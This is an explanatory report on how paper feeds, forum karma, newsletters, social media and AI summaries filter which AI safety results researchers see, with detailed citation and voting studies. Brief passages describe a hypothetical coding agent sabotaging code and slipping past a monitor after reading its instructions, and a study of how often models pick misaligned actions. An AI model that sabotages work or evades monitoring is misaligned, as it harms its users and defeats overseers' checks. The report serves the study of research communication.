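# How paper feeds, social media and AI-generated summaries shape which AI safety results researchers notice

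## How a safety paper reaches its readers

AI safety researchers study whether artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and develop methods to make them do so or to check that they do. Much of this work concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Researchers often publish first as preprints, which are papers put online before, or without, review by other experts. Many computer science preprints go to arXiv, a free repository that Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991. Volunteer moderators check that each submission fits its subject area and has scholarly value, but arXiv does not review whether the findings are right.

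More AI safety papers appear than anyone can read, so researchers depend on filters. A filter is anything that determines what a reader sees of the published papers. Examples include emails of new titles, posts on X (formerly Twitter), newsletters, feeds that rank papers by votes, and summaries that a language model writes or reads aloud.

### What counts as a safety result

A safety result is a finding about whether AI systems behave as intended, or about a method for getting them to do so or for checking that they do. Some results are much easier to share than others.

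The easiest result to pass on is probably a simple positive one, a one-sentence finding that a method works. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports one. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. The team then gave every model scenarios with a choice between an action aligned with human intentions and a misaligned one. On the main question set, the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model trained with the extra documents picked it 9% of the time.

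That finding has caveats. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a choice between two answers is a narrow test of behaviour. The synthetic documents also covered the same scenarios as the main questions, although the drop was about as large (40% to 6%) on questions for which the team had generated no documents. The headline figures are from before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%.

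The same paper contains an alarming result, a finding that a model does something dangerous or unexpected. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs to the training data raised the misaligned share from 45% to 51%. This rise did not carry over to the other question set, and after post-training the model trained on those documents did better than the ordinary one. The paper has stronger evidence for the same worry. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the training data, the misaligned share fell from 45% to 31%. Someone who sees only the subtitle, *AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment*, can't tell that adding documents raised the share by six points in one case and lowered it by 36 in the other.

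A negative result is a finding that a method fails or does no better than a simpler one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) has an example concerning R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

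F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the current release, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models had a lower F1, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The problem is the scoring rule. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as random guessing. Explaining why F1 misleads here takes a formula, but "always answering 'unsafe' beats five real models" would make a good post, so negative results are not always hard to spread.

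Some papers fit under more than one label. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, 2026) tested four methods from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, on 400 medical cases, 144 of them hazardous. One model flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases, yet a simple probe of its internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly. Even the best of the four methods corrected only a minority of the errors. A post could truthfully report that models' internal activity distinguishes hazardous cases from harmless ones, or that nobody can yet use that information reliably, and readers would come away with opposite impressions.

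### How many papers there are

arXiv received around 3,000 submissions a month in 2001, according to Physics Today. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave the repository's own later figures: 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. AI tools account for part of the recent rise, since they speed up both research and writing. On October 1, 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. The cap did not reverse the trend in its first month. October brought a record 42,152 submissions, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported,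 or about 1,360 a day.

Those totals also cover physics, mathematics and other subjects, and include papers that moderators later reject. AI has grown faster, with arXiv's artificial intelligence category increasing more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

The best figures for safety papers come from a count at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2019, the three conferences accepted 9 safety papers, or 0.3% of all accepted papers. There were 101 (1.5%) in 2023 and 999 out of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to be added. That is already about 19 a week, and reading them at two hours each would fill a working week. A language model classified the papers from titles and abstracts alone, and the exact share depends on where one draws the blurry line between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness or truthfulness.

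The count also misses workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, company reports and blog posts, which together make up a large part of safety work. Across all years it includes only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum many safety researchers use, draws on a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its author thinks most of them are not substantive. If that is even roughly right, a filter that discards most safety papers could be helping its readers.

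### How researchers say they keep up

One MIT PhD student who works on interpretability described a weekday routine that usually takes less than 15 minutes. The student first checks Twitter, following almost exclusively people and organisations in AI safety, and then reads LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical posts. Finally, the student scans a single page that lists the previous day's arXiv titles from several computer science categories, without duplicates, and more often than not finds one worth clicking on.

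On the Effective Altruism Forum, peterhartree (2024) asked *How do you follow AI (safety) news?* because people working in AI safety, including leaders in the field, sometimes learned of important papers months or years later than they would have wished. The daily sources peterhartree listed included private Slack and Signal groups, Twitter's algorithmic "For you" page, and a newsletter called AI News, usually read only to the end of its Twitter recap. Posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum arrived as audio, through podcast feeds that carry only posts with at least 30 karma, the vote score on those forums. Of the promising items saved to a reading inbox, peterhartree read about one in five. Big stories were rarely missed, but peterhartree guessed that several items of personal interest were missed every week.

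In this routine, a paper passes through several filters before it reaches the reader. A researcher posts about it, other users promote the post, and the reader sees a newsletter that summarises the day's posts. peterhartree later added another filter by building an app that collects every tweet mentioned in a set of favourite newsletters.

Other people in the thread relied on a single digest. Yonatan Cale wrote that Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter had covered almost everything important that Cale had seen up to then. *Who I follow*, a spring 2026 LessWrong post by a newsletter writer who spends several hours a day keeping up, recommends Mowshowitz to anyone who would follow only one person. But it advises readers to skim, because Mowshowitz had published about 97,000 words in the first half of April. AISafety.com now has a page of recommended newsletters, podcasts, forums and X accounts, which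 *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* introduced on the Effective Altruism Forum.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Few people write publicly about their reading habits, and those who do already use forums and may pay closer attention than most. None of them recorded how they found each paper or which papers they missed.

### Several audiences

These accounts also come from one part of the field. The conference count had the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and only 150 of them had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. That is a lower bound, because the list was incomplete and the search missed some links. Still, much of the growth has come from researchers outside the group that the forums and newsletters mainly serve.

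Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related divide between work on AI safety and work on AI ethics. Safety, in their usage, centres on highly capable systems, deception and existential risk, while ethics centres on present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set.

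In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if they shuffled the labels at random. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but this is close to the 52.9% found with shuffled labels, because a few prolific authors connect most of any such network. The camps also overlap considerably, although most collaborations stayed within one of them: about half of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists.

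The study measured co-authorship, which doesn't show who reads whom, and it left out preprints. Its findings still make it risky to treat "the field" as one readership. People who build their feeds from colleagues and colleagues' colleagues will see different papers depending on where they start, and a result widely discussed on LessWrong may be unknown at a fairness conference.

### From full text to spoken summary

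Suppose a team builds a monitor, a second AI model that watches a coding agent and raises an alarm when the agent tries to sabotage the code. The team posts a paper about it on arXiv, and several shorter versions appear over the following week.

| Version | What it contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, 30 pages | The monitor catches 92% of planted sabotage in simulated projects, but 60% when the agent has read the monitor's instructions. One honest task in 20 sets off a false alarm. The authors tested two small models and think the method may help in practice. | Nothing |
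| Abstract, 200 words | The monitor catches 92% of sabotage in simulated projects and may help in practice. | The 60%, the false alarms, the size of the models |
| Feed entry | The title, the opening lines of the abstract and a vote count | Whatever the abstract's later lines contained |
| Post on X | "New monitor catches 92% of AI sabotage" | The simulation and the word "may" |
| Spoken summary, one minute | "Researchers can now catch AI agents that sabotage code" | The number |

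Selection determines which papers a reader sees at all. The arXiv listing includes every paper in its category, but the monitor paper enters an upvote-ranked daily feed only if somebody adds it. Such feeds carry only a small part of arXiv. *Paper Espresso* (2026) analysed one of this kind over 35 months. The post reaches its author's followers and whoever else the platform's algorithm shows it to. The audio exists only if a listener or a producer picked this paper over hundreds of others.

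Compression determines how much of the paper's content reaches the reader. It is unavoidable, and much of what it removes is unimportant. The abstract in the table is faithful, meaning that the paper supports everything in it, but its coverage is poor because it omits important points, above all the drop to 60%. The post goes further and overgeneralises, stating the finding more broadly than the study supports, because the 92% held only in simulated projects. The spoken version adds a certainty distortion, a change in how sure a claim sounds, by turning "may help" into "can now". Real summaries vary, but tests of AI-written ones have found that they often omit such limits.

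Choosing papers and describing them can go wrong independently. A newsletter might describe its papers accurately but include only those with encouraging results, and a feed might choose papers well but attach a misleading sentence to each. The two problems may also reinforce each other. If people are quicker to share "catches 92% of AI sabotage" than a version that includes the 60% figure, then leaving out that caveat helps the paper spread.

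### Popular because good, or because shown

This raises the questions of whether the filters favour simple positive results, whether they remove caveats, and whether they change which problems researchers believe are solved.

Measuring whether a filter favours some results requires knowing which papers it had to choose from. A feed in which 80% of the papers report positive results shows no preference if 80% of all new papers do too. Lost caveats are easier to study, because anyone can compare a summary with its source. Beliefs are the hardest to measure, because researchers change their minds for many reasons, including good evidence, and a person who repeats an overstated claim online may privately know it is overstated. No known study has followed the same safety papers through all three steps, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, where the papers, readers and posting habits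 may differ.

Popularity poses a further problem, especially for the questions about favouritism and belief. Suppose that papers in some newsletter collect 20 citations each on average, and papers outside it collect 8. The newsletter's editor presumably picks papers that look important, and many of those would have done well anyway, so the newsletter probably doesn't account for all 12 extra citations. If its papers would have reached 15 citations unaided, then 7 of the 12 come from self-selection, the tendency of better or more appealing papers to be the ones that get promoted. The remaining 5 are the visibility effect, the extra attention that a paper gets only because someone showed it more prominently.

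Self-selection and a visibility effect look identical from the outside. If self-selection explains nearly everything, the newsletter saves its readers time but has little influence on which results become well known. A large visibility effect would mean that the editor's tastes or a ranking algorithm help determine which findings other researchers cite and build on. The cleanest way to tell the two apart is to promote papers at random, so that the promoted papers are no better on average than the rest. Editors seldom do this, so researchers have often had to look for near-random differences in visibility, such as a paper's position in a list whose order is unrelated to merit.

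## Listing order, votes and hand-written digests, 2002 to 2022

arXiv's daily list of new papers comes close to providing that kind of accident. Each weekday, arXiv emails subscribers the new papers in their subject area and posts the same list on a web page. In the early 2000s the papers appeared roughly in the order in which arXiv had received them. Each came with its full abstract, so only the first two fitted on a screen, and the astrophysics list averaged about 30. Readers who came across a paper later could not tell where in the list it had been, so its position could matter only through what people read on the day.

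### First place on the arXiv list

Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that papers at or near the top of the astrophysics list received about twice as many citations, on average, as papers further down. But authors could aim for the top by submitting just after the daily deadline of 16:00 US Eastern time, since a paper that arrived then would open the next day's list. Five times as many astrophysics papers arrived in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute slot outside 16:00 to 16:30. If authors were timing their best work this way, self-selection alone could explain the extra citations.

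Dietrich (2008) used submission times to compare papers that reached the top three after arriving within five minutes of the deadline, papers that reached the top three despite arriving more than 90 minutes after it, and papers in positions 26 to 30. Both top-three groups did better than the papers lower down, and the papers whose authors had rushed did best.

Haque and Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, repeated the test in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (2009), using 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004. They counted a paper as early if it arrived in the first 10 minutes after the deadline, as 1,049 did, and as not early if it arrived after the first 30 minutes. They left out the 643 papers in between because their authors' intentions were unclear. Of the papers that were not early, 147 still reached first place, because few authors had rushed that day or because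 arXiv had removed a paper above them.

They also compared medians, because a few heavily cited papers can distort an average. At least three and a half years after publication, early papers had a median of 20 citations and the others had 9. Among papers that were not early, those in the top three positions had a median of 12, against 9 for those in positions 10 to 40. Visibility therefore seems to account for roughly three citations of the 11-citation gap between early papers and the others, and self-selection for most of the rest. This split is approximate because differences between medians don't add up exactly.

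The pattern also held in two areas of particle physics. The table gives how much higher the median was for papers listed first than for papers lower down the list.

| | Astrophysics | Particle theory | Particle phenomenology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, all papers in first place | +83% | +50% | +100% |
| Citations, papers there by accident | +44% | +38% | +71% |
| Early downloads, all papers in first place | +82% | +61% | +58% |
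| Early downloads, papers there by accident | +53% | +44% | +46% |

Authors who aimed for the top of the list seem to have judged their own work fairly well. They also took more care with the submission. In astrophysics, 63% of early papers listed the authors' institutions, compared with 43% of the others. But about one in ten of the early papers listed first had received at most one citation.

Haque and Ginsparg suggest that readers gradually drop out as they go down a list. At each entry, a reader may stop to open the paper, or get interrupted, and never return to the rest. The extra readers at the top may produce a few early citations, which bring in more readers and more citations. A 1991 study by Phillips and colleagues offers some support for this. They reported that research papers gained citations when a major newspaper covered them, but not when the newspaper prepared stories about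 them during a strike and did not distribute those stories. But extra readers don't always lead to citations. Davis and colleagues reported in 2008 that when they made randomly chosen journal articles free to read, downloads rose, but the articles were no more likely to have been cited a year later.

The papers that reached the top of arXiv's listing by accident were also not quite a random sample. They did so on days when few authors were competing for the top position, and those days may have differed in other ways. Some people who submitted 40 minutes after the deadline may still have been hoping for a good position. Dietrich also tried a stricter 90-minute cutoff, which makes that less likely, and found a result in the same direction.

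None of these papers were about AI, and computer scientists may have read the list differently. *Last but not Least* (2010), a follow-up to this work, found that papers near the end of the daily announcements also gained readers and citations. It reported that about 85% of the people who read the computer science listings on the web used a page that showed papers in reverse order, so computer scientists may have benefited from having their papers listed last. The lists are now much longer than 30 papers, which gives readers more chances to stop before reaching the other end.

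Haque and Ginsparg ended by warning that recommending papers because many people have just read them would amplify accidents of visibility. Early downloads predict later citations, which makes them an appealing basis for recommendations, but those accidents also raise early downloads. An online shop sells more by steering customers towards popular items, but a scholarly site that concentrates attention on fewer papers could harm both authors and readers. Some arXiv users proposed shuffling the daily list. Others objected that this would make papers promoted by their authors, which were better cited on average, harder to notice. Haque and Ginsparg preferred to give each reader a personal order, so that no single list would influence what a whole field reads.

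### What other people's votes do

On a site that ranks by votes, a paper's position depends on what earlier readers thought of it, which could be better than ranking by arrival time. Early voters also influence later ones, both by moving a paper up the page and by showing that somebody liked it.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar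 listeners, so any difference between their charts came from chance and from people influencing one another.

The experiment ran in two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants who could see the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much like a ranked feed. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient:

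G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

Here mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs. G is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if a single song gets every download. They measured unpredictability as the difference between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another contributes a difference of four percentage points.

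In both versions, songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds with visible counts than in the group without them, and a song's success varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column. Quality still mattered, if measured by a song's popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any level of success.

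In a 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters reversed the songs' popularity ranking for some of the 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

People choosing free music have little reason to be careful. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), ran a similar test on a real news site where users vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they gave randomly chosen comments a single fake upvote or downvote as soon as each appeared. The experiment included 101,281 comments, of which 95,290 were controls according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

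In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), the next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. Users showed no sign of correcting the fake upvotes later, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but also enough corrective upvotes to cancel their effect on final ratings. Taylor explained that the fake votes led more people to vote, but that changes in opinion were also a significant part of the effect.

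MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reported that this herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist who was not involved in the research, wondered whether subjective or emotional topics are more prone to it. If so, readers of technical work may be less easily swayed, although discussions of AI risk can also be subjective and emotional.

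A larger test gave partly different results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on Reddit, where higher scores move an item up the page. In a sample of 93,019 posts, one extra upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. An upvote had no such effect on the average score of comments. Downvotes lowered final scores by 5% for posts and 37% for comments, whereas voters on the other site had corrected for them. Glenski and Weninger also mention a survey in which Reddit users thought other people's votes had little effect on their own.

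The 25% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a forum about AI safety. But the experiments make it likely that early votes can raise some posts well above where their content alone would have placed them. They also suggest that votes are better at filtering out very weak work than at ranking the large middle group, which presumably includes most papers.

### How karma works on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

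Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, and much of the field's informal reading passes through LessWrong. Readers there vote a post's karma up or down, and the front page balances karma against age, so posts with more upvotes stay near the top for longer. LessWrong's guide asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, so high karma doesn't mean that readers checked a result, or even that they agree with it. The site added a separate agree/disagree vote in 2022, but only for comments.

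Votes also carry different weights. Users earn karma from votes on their own posts and comments, and the more they have, the more their votes count. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote by holding down the button. These are some of the values that jimrandomh and others list on LessWrong:

| Voter's karma | Points from a strong vote |
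|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Three strong votes from users with 25,000 karma can take a post to 30 points, the threshold for some of the podcast feeds that peterhartree listened to. It would take 30 newcomers casting normal votes to reach the same score. LessWrong defends the weighting as a way to give more influence to people who have earned the community's trust. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which uses the same software, one user commenting on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* objected that giving insiders up to 16 times the voting power encourages groupthink. Another replied that weighted votes protect the quality of discussion when many new people arrive. Both could be right, because a system that preserves a community's standards also tends to preserve its tastes.

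Soon after Muchnik and colleagues published their experiment, the LessWrong post *Meta* discussed what it meant for karma. The post argued that the bias would be worse on a forum that sorts comments by popularity, which the news site in the experiment did not do. A strong vote from an established user also changes a score by more than the single point used in the experiment. Nobody seems to have tested for the bias on LessWrong by adding random votes.

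Most votes on these forums are upvotes, so a post that many people feel able to judge will usually gather more karma than a specialised one. Posts about the community itself benefit from this on the Effective Altruism Forum. A technical negative result that only a few dozen people can evaluate would be at a disadvantage, however good it is.

Communities also reward different kinds of posts. One forum user sorted 189 posts that had appeared on both the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong into categories and compared their karma. For every 100 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, factual posts about AI safety received about 80 on LessWrong, while hypothetical ones received about 150. The categories were one person's judgement and the statistical model was crude, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

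The Alignment Forum limits whose votes count. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, described it as a place where established researchers could have high-level discussions and newcomers could still take part. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where it has ordinary karma and a second score that only Alignment Forum members can affect. Members can also promote posts from LessWrong to the Forum.

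When the AI Alignment Forum published its *Welcome & FAQ!* in 2021, it had 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's work. Working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify for membership. The site described its ratings as a distributed form of peer review, but unlike a journal's reviews, votes come without reasons, and the voter may not have read the whole paper. Members came from several organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, but the selection probably favoured research that existing members found interesting.

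LessWrong's moderators also pick about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to subscribers, of whom there were over 30,000 in January 2025. More than half typically open the email. Curation may therefore matter more for a post about a safety result than another 20 points of karma.

### The Alignment Newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter, the best-documented hand-written digest in the field, started as a way to save colleagues' time. Rohin Shah was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley. At a seminar, somebody suggested taking turns to find new papers and send them round. Shah was already finding papers for himself, so he offered to do it for everyone, with short summaries and advice on who should read what. He circulated the newsletter internally for nearly two months before making it public in April 2018.

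In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah wrote that he found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for sorting through arXiv papers. By 2019 Arxiv Sanity had almost stopped working for him, and Twitter was showing him more attention-grabbing and controversial material even though he tried not to click on it. His hand-written digest therefore depended partly on algorithms that its readers never saw. He also often left out good work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means to be an agent, because he found it hard to understand.

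The summaries were originally meant to help readers decide whether to read a paper. Later Shah wanted some of them to replace the paper, and he often tried to make a summary more useful than the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion together. Each issue took 15 to 20 hours, including the time of two other contributors. Readers could also search a spreadsheet of everything the newsletter had covered.

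Shah thought the opinions, which he kept separate from the summaries, were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that people write papers about ideas they believe are important, so even honest papers lean towards the positive. A researcher who didn't do the work can help readers judge how much it matters. This outside judgment directly counters the tendency of simple positive results to look better than they are, and a list of titles or a vote count offers nothing comparable.

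But Shah included harsh critiques only in a private version of the newsletter for CHAI. He left them out of the public version because he expected that talking to the authors would improve his view of a paper about 90% of the time, he didn't want to alienate people, and he worried about his influence on the field. He acknowledged that these omissions could give readers wrong impressions. Readers who relied on the newsletter to learn which results were weak lost some of the most useful information, though the policy also kept out criticism based on misunderstandings.

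Shah thought that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so a mistaken opinion in it could spread through an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it and then treat the agreement as further evidence. He was not very worried, because each issue contained so much that he doubted any single idea would stick. Only themes that he repeated often seemed risky to him. A reader suggested printing two contributors' opinions on the same paper to show that informed people disagreed.

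After a year the newsletter had 889 subscribers, several times the 100 to 200 people Shah thought worked on AI safety research and strategy. Slightly more than half of subscribers opened a typical issue, and 10–15% clicked on a link. Social media affected its growth as well as its contents. The newsletter gained 112 subscribers in the week Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted about his favourite newsletters.

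Shah could not tell whether any of this changed what researchers knew. Apart from one colleague's comments, he got a comment on the content only once every three or four weeks. Perhaps readers agreed with him, or used the newsletter as a list of links. One reader wrote that without it they wouldn't know how to find all the relevant new papers. Shah's best guess was that the newsletter was worth the 300 to 400 extra hours he had put into it, but he saw a real chance that it wasn't.

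### Which materials appeal to whom

Better evidence on readers came in 2022, when the host of AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, surveyed people about alignment resources. The host had other people promote the survey to make it less obvious who was behind it. Respondents rated the usefulness of each resource they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and 99 people rated at least one.

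The 80,000 Hours podcast and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* ranked highest when the survey multiplied each average rating by the number of people who gave a rating. The Alignment Newsletter ranked fifth overall but second among people trying to move into the field, so it served learners as well as the researchers Shah had in mind.

People with paid jobs in technical alignment research gave the newsletter an average of 3.2, slightly above the 3.1 they gave to conversations with other researchers at conferences. However, its combined score in this group was at most 19, which, at an average of 3.2, means no more than about six of them rated it. Those few found it very useful, but the survey can't show how widely professionals read it.

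Professionals also recommended different things to colleagues and newcomers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each source on a scale from 0 to 4. AXRP scored 3.3 for colleagues and 1.9 for newcomers, while Robert Miles's explanatory videos scored 2.6 for colleagues and 3.4 for newcomers. When both groups vote on the same forum, a post's vote total can't show which group found it useful.

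In a pilot study, about 28 researchers from outside the alignment community each read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They were recruited from a random selection of authors at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. They rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

*More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked lowest, although the study's organizers thought both were great and knew that many effective altruists did too. Participants often asked for more empirical evidence and less philosophy, and some disliked the emphasis on existential risk.

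The sample was small, everyone saw the materials in the same order, and the pieces differed in length, style and conclusions. The researchers might have disliked the Carlsmith talk because it was philosophical, because it argued for an alarming view, or because it came late in a long sequence. The materials were also introductions to a subject, not papers with results. Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that popularity in one community predicts popularity in another. The LessWrong voters who favoured hypothetical posts and the conference authors who asked for evidence would probably rank the same safety papers quite differently.

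### A digest with opinions and a bare ranking

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) is a digest in the tradition of Shah's newsletter. Its January 2026 issue covers seven papers. For each paper, it explains why the problem matters, what the team did and how the results fit with earlier work. It also points out limitations of most of the papers.

One of the seven is *Alignment Pretraining*, the paper by Tice, Radmard and colleagues on training models with documents about well-behaved AIs. Besides the headline result, the digest gives the figures after post-training and mentions that the models were small and the test was multiple-choice. It also notes that the team trained each model only once, so some of the difference between models could be due to chance, and that nobody has explained why the model trained on stories of misbehaving AIs later outperformed the ordinary one. Upvote counts, such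 as those on Hugging Face, can't convey any of this.

The caveats appear only in the body of the digest, though. The highlights at the top give the fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, so a reader who stops there gets a simple positive result, much as they would from a post on X.

The digest is also one person's selection. Its author, Johannes Gasteiger, works on alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Gasteiger (2025) describes it as a list of favourite papers. Five of the seven papers in the January issue have an Anthropic affiliation. That may only reflect how much safety research the company publishes, and readers can take the affiliations into account because the digest prints them next to the titles. But Shah valued opinions from someone who hadn't done the work, and he worried about the lack of a fresh perspective when he covered his own posts. A colleague's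 view falls between an outsider's and an author's. None of the seven papers mainly reports that a method failed, but one issue is too little to tell whether Gasteiger avoids such papers or the month had few good ones.

A bare ranking combines the judgement of many people, takes each of them a second or two, and can cover far more papers than one editor could read. It can also highlight work that a particular editor wouldn't understand, as long as enough voters do. But a score mixes interest, agreement, audience size and the luck of the first few votes, and a reader can't separate them. A digest can be just as wrong about a paper, but it includes the editor's reasons, so a reader who knows the subject can argue with them.

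A digest that covered everything would avoid the problem of selection, but it would again leave researchers with too much to read. Arb Research leaves a good deal out of its yearly review of technical AI safety and still calls it "too long to read". It also offers a spreadsheet.

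## Whether posts on Twitter and X make papers more cited, 2016 to 2025

A post on X can show a new paper to thousands of people almost as soon as the paper appears. Papers that get many posts also tend to get more citations. Peoples, Midway and colleagues (2016), in *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research*, found this among 1,599 ecology papers, and other researchers have found it in fields including ornithology and urology.

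But self-selection could explain this, because people mostly post about papers that interest them. In the ecology data, the number of tweets about a paper predicted its citations, but adding the number of people following the accounts that tweeted did not detectably improve the prediction. If tweets work by showing papers to more people, we would expect follower counts to matter. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers tweet about papers with more citations. This may be because large audiences bring citations or because prominent scientists are good at picking papers.

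### Two accounts that share other people's papers

The most relevant study for AI researchers is *Position*, by Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024). They looked for people on X who regularly shared new arXiv papers with a large audience and didn't mainly promote their own work. Only two qualified, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. In tweets from December 2018 to October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers, or about five a day, and Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. They shared half of the papers within 24 hours of their appearance on arXiv and 95% within a week, long before anyone could know how many citations the papers would get.

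For each shared paper, the team looked for a similar one that the curators hadn't shared. They matched the papers on nine characteristics:

- The year, the conference or journal, and whether the paper was free to read had to be the same.
- The number of authors had to fall in the same range, as did four measures of the authors' standing. These were the first author's total citations and h-index, and the highest value of each among all the authors. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)
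- The topic had to be as close as possible. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and the team chose the candidate whose numbers were most similar.

This produced matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. Those Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12. Gaps this large in samples of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

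The matching leaves room for other explanations, though. One of the shared papers, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, is about models repeating passages from their training data. Its match was a study of how much training on altered copies of existing data helps. Both papers concern training data, but the first touches on privacy and copyright and probably had a wider potential readership. The team also couldn't match papers on the authors' institutions, because the records were too incomplete. A paper from a famous company might attract both a post from AK and extra citations.

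To check for differences in quality, Weissburg and colleagues compared the papers' scores from conference reviewers. They found scores for both papers in 939 of 7,222 pairs, and the shared papers did not score significantly higher. This makes it less likely that the curators simply picked better research. But the comparison covers only 13% of the pairs, and reviewers may care more about whether a paper is sound than whether people will want to talk about it.

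### Using review scores to correct the estimate

The team also used the review scores to correct for differences that the matching had missed. A hidden advantage, such as an unusually good idea, should raise a paper's review scores as well as its citations. A post on X should raise only the citations. Subtracting the difference in reviews from the difference in citations should therefore remove the hidden advantage and leave the effect of the post:

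ATET = E[Y − N | shared] − E[Y − N | not shared]

ATET stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", which here means the effect of sharing on the papers that the curators shared. Y is 1 if a paper is highly cited and 0 otherwise. N is 1 if reviewers gave the paper a high score and 0 otherwise. E[ ] means the average, taken first over the shared papers and then over the matched ones.

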